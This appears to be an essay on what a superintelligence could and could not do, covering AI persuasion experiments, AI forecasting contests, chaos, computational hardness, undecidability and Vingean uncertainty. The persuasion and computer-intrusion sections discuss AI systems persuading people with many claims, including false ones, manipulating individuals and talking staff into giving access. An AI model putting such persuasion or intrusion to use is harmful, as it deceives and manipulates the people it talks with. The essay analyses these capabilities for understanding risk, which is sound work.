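*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on a British policy issue, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group talked with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than those chats did.

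| Persuaders | Number | Shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The debaters did 3.6 points better than random online workers, and the AI systems did 4.6 points better than the debaters.

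Most of this lead seems to have come from the AI's ability to write much more in the same time. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims appeared to work about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

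These figures allow a rough estimate of how much further the same method could go. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and it added 4.2 points. To gain another 4.2 points, the AI would have to make about 114 claims. At its usual rate of claims per word, that would take nearly 6,000 words, which most people need about 25 minutes to read, compared with 14 minutes for the whole conversation.

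Adding more facts can therefore increase persuasion only a little further, at least in a short written conversation. Other methods may increase it much more. A superintelligence might find the single argument that would change a particular person's mind, without needing the other 113. No persuader in the experiments could do that reliably, so we can't tell from the results how well it would work.

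The history of AI persuasion doesn't settle the matter either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and that an earlier system built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. Machines have improved a great deal since then, but they may have used up the easy gains.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked with either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

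*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. For persuasion, this is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a good cause is at most a very mild case of that. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since even a very clever person can't easily talk a dog out of its bone. The experiments show that a machine can outdo experts at persuading volunteers who have little to lose. A bank employee who would be sacked for approving the wrong transfer is likely to be harder to persuade.

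Most of the effect on people's opinions also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but the study didn't test this.

Even a small effect on people's views could matter if a system talked to enough people. One AI system could hold a million conversations at once, which no canvassing firm could do. But it would need a million people willing to talk about politics for fifteen minutes, and rival campaigns could use AI too. In political persuasion, a superintelligence might gain more from reaching more people than from being better at changing their minds.

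### Forecasting

A forecaster gives a probability that something will happen, such as a 70% chance that a government falls by June, and gets a better score the closer that probability is to the outcome. The people with the best records are called superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Forecasts can therefore be much better than those of ordinary forecasters, but it is harder to say how much better they can be than those of superforecasters.

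Until recently, AI systems were clearly worse than professional forecasters at predicting events. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives results from quarterly contests between the two on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap was not closing. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

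In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. One man built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

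ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems, compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For the best system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The test found no clear difference, though there may still be one.

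Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Because the superforecasters worked mostly alone, ForecastBench also hasn't tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

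Some of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows how likely the bettors think each one is. Forecasters see this price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at all 527 forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen. None reliably did better, after allowing for the few in such a large group that would look good by luck.

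Perhaps market prices are already close to the best possible forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view would suggest. The systems may also have relied too much on the price to improve on it. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, meaning it copied them almost exactly.

Profits from betting would be better evidence of headroom, because a bettor makes money in the long run only by being right when the market is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Someone making fair bets would have about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that by luck. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among enough traders a few will be that lucky. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had gained 6% since June.

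Someone who wants power needs conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what would happen if they did one thing instead of another. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts of what will happen in a test about a year ago, and experts still think they are worse than top superforecasters. Researchers are now testing AI systems on a strategy game because, unlike an election, it can be replayed with one decision changed. AI systems also have no long record of forecasting several years ahead, which is the kind of forecasting that matters most for Barak and Edelman's argument.

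So AI systems have probably caught up with good forecasters on short-term questions. But scoring about the same as the best people doesn't show whether those people are near the limit of what can be predicted or far below it. AI systems do have a clear advantage in cost. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while an AI system may need ten minutes and a few dollars. A company could ask an AI system about thousands of decisions that nobody would pay a team of experts to consider.

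### Breaking into computers

A machine can learn computer security much more easily than politics, because an attack either works or fails, usually within minutes, and the machine can practise on its own copy of a program without anyone noticing. Karnofsky has the impression that security holes are common and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. If so, a system that searched faster and more thoroughly could find far more, much as a program trained to look for flaws found the ring trick.

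Any one program has a limited number of flaws, though, and defenders can look for them too. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could make much wider use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If the proof is correct and the specification covers everything that matters, even a superintelligence can't make the program violate the specification, just as it can't beat someone who plays draughts perfectly.

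Real specifications leave things out. A proof about a program usually assumes that the hardware works, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password. A very persuasive system might therefore get into a network without finding a flaw in the network's software. Many organisations also run old programs and are slow to replace them, so better tools for defenders may take years to protect these organisations.

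Attackers also have an advantage over defenders because they need only one usable flaw. If a program has 1,000 such flaws and the defenders remove 99% of them, ten are left. But the program's owners can search it for flaws before they release it, and a single repair can protect everyone who installs it.

Researchers often test attacking skill on simulated networks, where a system has to get through a series of stages to reach a target. Any system that completes every stage gets full marks, so a vastly better one can't score higher. These networks are also built with a way through, which a well-protected real network may not have, and the task is easier still if nobody is watching for intruders. Full marks would show that a system could do a skilled intruder's work on that network, but researchers would have to keep building harder networks to find out how much more it could do.

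## What could no system do, however intelligent?

Even a superintelligence couldn't beat perfect play at draughts. Outside games, the clearest limits come from small errors that grow, problems that need too much computing, questions that logic leaves open, and facts that left no trace. Writers disagree about how much these limits would hold a superintelligence back in practice.

### Twelve bounces

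In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew the position of every object and every force acting on it. In the AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that it would need to know the present exactly, and nobody can. In a chaotic system, any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially, so knowing the system's present state roughly is no help in predicting its state much later. Even a superintelligence would make such predictions badly, so the task has little headroom.

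*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simple case in which a player launches a ball among three round discs and tries to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible. The discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius of R = 2 cm, and they are at least L = 5 cm apart.

Suppose the ball reaches a disc a tiny distance d to one side of its intended path. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way. The angle differs by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the ball has travelled to the next disc, it is off course by at least

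(2L/R) × d = 5d

After N bounces, the error is at least 5ᴺ times its original size. If the launch is off by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc might miss it completely. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces, however good their computer.

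He says quantum mechanics forbids a more precise launch, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly an object can have both a position and a speed. That isn't quite right for a steel ball, which is heavy enough that the principle would allow precision at least a million times finer. But a launch a million times more precise would add only eight or nine bounces.

The same rule applies to any system in which errors double at a steady rate:

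horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate extend a forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. A superintelligence could build better instruments and models, but each improvement would add very little foresight. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts seem to have improved at a steady rate over the years. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially, while forecasting gets exponentially harder the further ahead one looks.

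### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long thought that the weather on a particular day can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz then gave a reason to think the limit might be absolute. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, together they could never add more than two days.

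If Lorenz is right, no starting measurements, however precise, should lead to a good forecast for a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for some that would. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather records. They made 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and compared each one with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast, gradually extending it from two days to two weeks.

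The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the process to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33 days. Their changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so the new conditions were plausible.

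However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The changes to the starting conditions may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, that model's four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. GraphCast uses a grid of squares about 110 km wide, which is too coarse to show the small features where errors should grow fastest.

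In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by changing the starting conditions. So a close match doesn't show that the starting conditions were right.

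Vonich and Hakim also kept only those changes to the starting conditions that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts as well. Changing the starting conditions alone then reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, which suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit. Some of it may be overfitting, which means matching one stretch of weather without capturing anything true about the atmosphere.

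The two-week limit is therefore open to question, but these experiments don't show how to beat it in a real forecast. Even if the true limit were twice as long, a superintelligence couldn't tell you whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, though it could tell you how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson accept that the averages of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. In more complicated systems, the averages can also change unpredictably.

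Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. But a manipulator may not need exact predictions. The AI systems that out-argued elite debaters shifted opinions on average without predicting what each person would think next. Controlling one person for years would be much harder if small differences in their brain kept growing into different decisions.

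### Problems that grow too fast

Sometimes a system has all the information it needs but can't process it in time. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different trips, and 20 allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. With 60 cities, there are nearly as many trips as there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid checking every trip, but the work for every known method that guarantees the shortest one still grows exponentially in the worst case. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

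This is one of many problems that computer scientists call NP-hard. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for a huge number of others, including many in scheduling and circuit design. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems may have refuted in 2026, is a stronger assumption of the same kind. If it is false, some of these problems can be solved faster than people thought, though there may still be no fast method for them.

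The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses this theory in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue that even exponentially improving machines would run into problems they couldn't solve well. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, similarly argues that computational hardness is a more reliable basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

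The essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he says the argument depends on a chain of doubtful assumptions: that most useful tasks are hard in this sense, that the best system could therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than its rivals, and that it would benefit only slightly more from doing so.

Branwen mainly objects that complexity theory is about guaranteed perfect answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007, researchers had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a 1,000 km delivery round, that would add less than 500 metres. Perfect play in Go is out of reach for a similar reason, but programs still beat every human champion. Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity theory sets some limits on a superintelligence, but think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

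The theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine is. Two companies may face the same exponential growth in difficulty, but if one has computers a thousand times faster, it will finish in a day what takes the other nearly three years. Even a small advantage can be enough to win everything in a contest.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that complexity theory would keep machines near the human level. But Walsh points out that for some problems there are limits on how good a fast approximation can be. In one type of logic puzzle, for example, random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result on every such puzzle, even when all the conditions can be satisfied.

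Sometimes a nearly right answer is worthless. A 256-digit binary key with one wrong digit won't decrypt a message. Good encryption is also hard to break in the typical case as well as the worst. Trying every key would take far more energy than the Sun will give off in its lifetime, even if each guess used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit at room temperature.

In his reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most limits of this sort. That seems too optimistic, because the best general quantum method for searching through keys would still need about 10³⁸ steps.

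A superintelligence might find a flaw in the encryption method instead, since nobody has proved that the usual methods have none. Or it might get the message without solving the mathematical problem. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency did this by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping cables and stealing keys.

### Questions that logic leaves open

Faster computers wouldn't help with some questions. For example, Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a checker that could always tell. You could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. Your program would run forever if the result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist. The proof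 still works if the checker is a superintelligence, as long as it is a computer program.

A similar trick works against anyone who tells you what you are about to do. If a superintelligence announces that you will order soup, you can order salad. It could avoid this by sealing its written prediction in an envelope until you have ordered.

Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but this doesn't put any particular program beyond understanding. For example, a few lines of code could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. Nobody knows whether that program would ever stop, because the answer depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A superintelligence might well settle it.

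Kurt Gödel found a related limit in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could check its proofs, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from it. You can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but other true statements will still have no proof. Mathematicians have since found natural questions that no machine could settle from the standard axioms of mathematics, assuming those axioms are consistent. One is whether there is an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers but smaller than that of the points on a line.

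Walsh is right that more computing power will never make such problems solvable. Yampolskiy replies that a system doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent, since there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Yampolskiy's point seems stronger in practice. Designing a vaccine doesn't depend on a theory of infinities, and engineers who need a program to stop can write it in a restricted form that makes it easy to prove that it will.

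### Facts that left no trace

Suppose a spy turns each letter of a message into a number, adds a random number to each one, never uses those random numbers again and burns the list. Someone who has only the encrypted text can learn nothing about the message except its length, because every message of that length is equally consistent with the text. A superintelligence could write out all the possible messages, but it could not tell which was the real one.

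*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that even with infinite computing power, accuracy would still be limited wherever the uncertainty comes from things nobody can know. More thinking can give better probabilities, but it can't determine which of two pasts happened if both would have left exactly the same evidence.

Evidence can also disappear over time. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) retells the story of a forecaster who had to predict whether tests would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who died in 2004. Half of any polonium-210 decays every 138 days, so when investigators opened the grave in 2012, only about one part in two million of any original dose would have been left. After twenty years, a lethal dose of a millionth of a gram would probably be down to its last atom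 or gone, having decayed into a common form of lead that is also found in ordinary soil. A superintelligence could look for other evidence, such as a letter or a witness, but if there were none, it could only guess.

People may mistake information they have overlooked for information that is missing. Sotala mentions software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. The likes contained this information, but no human reader would have found it. A superintelligence might recover a great deal from old records that historians consider exhausted, so it is hard to say in advance which facts are really lost. It could also run new experiments, though these take time.

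### Control without prediction

All these limits concern what a system can know or calculate, but people usually want a result. Branwen quotes a maxim, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need better vision if someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow.

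In real pinball, professional players can play for a long time because they keep the ball out of the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. As Heninger explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, rather than trying to predict how it will bounce between the discs.

Control can counteract chaos as well as avoid it. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and wanted to keep it within a millimetre of its intended path. Errors grow about fivefold between nudges, so each nudge would have to bring the ball back to within about 0.2 mm of the path, whether the ball bounced a hundred times or a million. Without nudges, keeping the ball within a millimetre for a hundred bounces would require a launch error about 10⁷⁰ times smaller than that, which is far more precise than physics allows.

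In Heninger's idealised game, the player can't touch the ball after launching it. Nothing can correct the growing error, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path beyond a dozen or so bounces. It could steer the ball by fitting the table with magnets, but that would change the game. Control without prediction therefore requires repeated intervention, with corrections that come faster than the errors grow. A system that people let act only once, or only through slow institutions, may not be able to intervene in this way.

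Other people can also limit what a system achieves. If you choose your moves in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, a superintelligence will win a third of the games on average, the same as a child. To do better, it would have to see the die, tamper with it or talk you out of using it.

People can sometimes prepare for events they can't predict. Nobody can say which day a hurricane will reach Florida next year, but a builder can make a roof strong enough to withstand most hurricanes. Such preparation doesn't help someone pick a dry day for a rocket launch a year in advance, but they can leave the date open until the forecast is good, as many planners already do.

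### How much room do these limits leave?

Sotala wrote his review partly to answer Neil Lawrence, who argues that there must be a limit to how useful intelligence can be, because the future quickly becomes too uncertain to predict. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but asks how close people are to them.

According to research on human experts, people become good at judging situations when the same signs reliably go with the same outcomes and they find out quickly whether they were right. Experience therefore helps weather forecasters and chess masters much more than stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, who mostly don't work under these conditions. How predictable a field is also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, even though the atmosphere was no more chaotic then.

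Sotala's main evidence that judgement can be better than the ordinary human level comes from superforecasters. In the first year of one forecasting project, they had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day forecasting on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did. Sotala takes this as a sign that better forecasts don't always require exponentially more work.

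He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that people can imagine only about three causes and six steps when they work out how a situation will develop. One professor used three factors, inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism. He overestimated how quickly unemployment would rise, because the government closed fewer factories than it had promised. A computer model could include the government's caution as a fourth factor, along with thousands of others, and adjust them all as results came in. However, it would need enough data to estimate all those factors, and there are few cases of countries leaving communism.

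Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction don't restrict AI much in practice, and that AI might even master fields that are now too hard for people. His evidence supports this best for questions that resolve within about a year, where some people clearly predict much better than others. Some of these questions may still leave little room for improvement, given that forecasters on ForecastBench failed to improve on market prices.

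The evidence is much weaker for longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, whom Sotala quotes, think such forecasts are impossible because history depends on accidents. For example, they suggest that the twentieth century could have gone differently if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

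Sotala, drawing on Tetlock, answers that the consequences of a surprise are often easier to predict than the surprise itself. Superforecasters may not have been able to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they can answer questions like whether the United States would then threaten the Taliban with war. A superintelligence that reacted to each surprise within minutes might gain a great deal from this, even if it could predict no further ahead than anyone else.

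## Can people picture what a much smarter mind would do?

Physics and logic rule out some feats but leave many others possible. To predict which of those a superintelligence would achieve, people have to imagine a mind smarter than their own. Some writers think people who try this greatly underestimate what such a mind could do, while others think they overestimate it.

### The village idiot and Einstein

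The word "intelligence" makes most people think of someone like Einstein. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, considers this a mistake because it treats the differences between people as all there is to intelligence and overlooks what all people have and lizards lack. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compares the differences between people to a few millimetres of height among giants.

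The mistake can make intelligence look weak. People know of penniless professors with an IQ of 160 and rich executives with an IQ of 120, and conclude that charm, drive and connections matter more than intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that charm and drive also come from the brain, and that no chimpanzee runs a company. Inventing guns also took intelligence, which people can miss when they say that intelligence is no match for a gun.

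A person who pictures a superintelligence as brilliant at chess but helpless at a dinner party leaves out much of what intelligence does for people. Yudkowsky thinks picturing a great diplomat such as Bismarck would be no better, because Bismarck and the village idiot are at nearly the same point on a scale of intelligence that begins with an amoeba.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls showing a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved the right-hand side for things like imaginary computers the size of Jupiter.

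Hofstadter had a point, because two people with similar brains can still perform very differently. Yudkowsky judges how far apart two minds are by the design of their brains, and he notes that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But a chimpanzee has all three too. A small difference in design can make a very large difference in performance, and Yudkowsky himself believes this happened when apes became human. In games, machines have often taken decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. The diagram is more convincing as a reminder that Einstein may be far from the top of the scale.

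### Brains or culture?

A related argument compares people with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but people have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. Early humans had no claws or armour, and an observer would have had no reason to expect their descendants to drive tanks. If a mind could surpass ours by as much as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's, people may be as unable to foresee what it would do as chimpanzees are to foresee helicopters.

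One objection is that much of this power comes from culture. People with brains like ours lived for more than 100,000 years with little more than fire and simple tools. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski jokes that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* can't build a boat to get home, even though one of them is a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts. Cegłowski thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as something in a single head, when much of it is spread across a civilisation.

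The anthropologist Joe Henrich has studied how inventions come about. In *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, Vinding quotes him as saying that they mostly come from lucky recombinations of existing ideas. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and each person adds only a little to a much longer process.

Supporters of the chimpanzee argument can reply that chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture and have got no further than simple tools. Something about the human brain lets people keep adding to what others have learned. An AI system could also start with most of what people have written. Genewein and colleagues think the culture of superintelligent systems could eventually develop much faster than ours. AI systems could share what they know directly, without having to put it into words as people do. They could also put one copy through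 many lifetimes of simulated practice and then duplicate that specialist as often as needed.

This is a good answer to Cegłowski's island argument, but it means the dangerous or useful thing would be a very fast civilisation instead of a lone genius. Civilisations also need mines, factories and laboratories, which can't be copied like a file.

Another weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that the step from ape to human happened only once. In comments on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, one reader points out that the mathematician Terence Tao is far cleverer than almost everyone else but doesn't have the advantage over them that a parent has over a toddler, and asks why machines would. Another replies that intelligence clearly dominates only when the gap is large, and that the gaps between people are often small enough for other things to outweigh them. That may be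 right, but the step from ape to human could also have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, as Deutsch believes. The comparison shows that a modest change to a brain can bring enormous power, but not that the next change would do the same.

### Foreseeing the loss but not the moves

As a young writer, the American novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first person with artificially increased intelligence, as a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that a writer who imagines minds greater than human ones reaches a point where extrapolation breaks down. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, reproduces his account.

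A novelist can partly imitate a character smarter than themselves by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. This makes the character seem to think faster than the novelist, but it won't produce an idea that the novelist could never have had.

Chess shows that prediction breaks down only partly. A club player facing Deep Blue can't always predict its exact moves, because if she could, she could play just as well by making those moves herself. Yet she can be almost certain that she will lose. Against a stronger program, she would be less able to predict the next move but more certain of the result. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty.

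The article compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities a human player assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that Deep Blue will make a move that seems to give away a rook, RandomBlue makes that move 5% of the time. She therefore expects the same of both programs on any single move, but not over a whole game. If every position offered such a blunder, RandomBlue would have an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves, and she would expect to beat it. When Deep Blue offers her a rook, she should assume that the move has an advantage she has missed.

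A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an Arbital page on the same idea, objects that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,000 years to work through three minutes of its thinking. The principle is about what someone can predict with the time and tools they have.

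Knowing an agent's goal can help people predict the outcome even when they can't predict the steps. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. People can sometimes learn something even without knowing the goal. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for.

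But most predictions of this kind depend on knowing the goal. The passenger would be wrong about the destination if his friend had decided to drive to the beach. Yudkowsky makes fun of people who ignore a system's goal with the example of someone who reasons that, because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had built it to search for winning positions. Similarly, engineers can say that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they chose a design they understood. Researchers who build an AI system without understanding how it works can't be nearly as sure what it will try to do.

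Predictions also get much harder when nobody can list the possible outcomes. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. People may not know what the equivalent would be for a system that acts in the wider world. *What is Vinge's principle?*, from an introductory guide to AI safety, gives geopolitics as an example of a field where the known rules don't tell us which outcomes are achievable. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, from the same guide, points out that even when people know the goal, they may be unable to foresee the side effects. A passenger may know that his friend will get him to the airport, but not whether the friend will hit a cyclist on the way.

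The opponent may also be weaker than it seems. Anyone who relied on the Go program KataGo's reputation would have expected it to beat an amateur who knew the ring trick, but it lost. And some positions are lost however well the player plays.

The prediction that a system will get what it wants is safe only if the system is good at the task and the goal is possible. Often we don't know whether the goal is possible, and that is what we want to find out. We can expect a superintelligence that is trying to cure ageing to search for a cure very well, but we can't conclude from this that a cure exists.

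### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky has tried to help people imagine a superintelligence by putting them in the position of one. His short story *That Alien Message* (May 2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand, rather than one in a million, is a potential Einstein.

One night, stars begin to change brightness, one at a time and about a second apart. Each gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as binary digits. Within five hours they notice that the digits come in groups of 32 and nearly repeat every 512 groups, which suggests rows in a grid. After 256 rows, or about a month and a half, the stars stop flickering. The whole message is 4,194,304 bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph.

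Scientists spend years studying the grid. Neighbouring groups resemble each other more along the rows than between them, so the grid isn't an ordinary flat picture. The scientists are left with two theories, that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step according to simple rules. To check that they aren't just fitting theories to the data, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the remaining 224.

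Ten years later a second grid arrives. It is consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rules out the leading automaton theories, so physicists work out equations for the motion. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motion is changing, and they have to revise the equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect.

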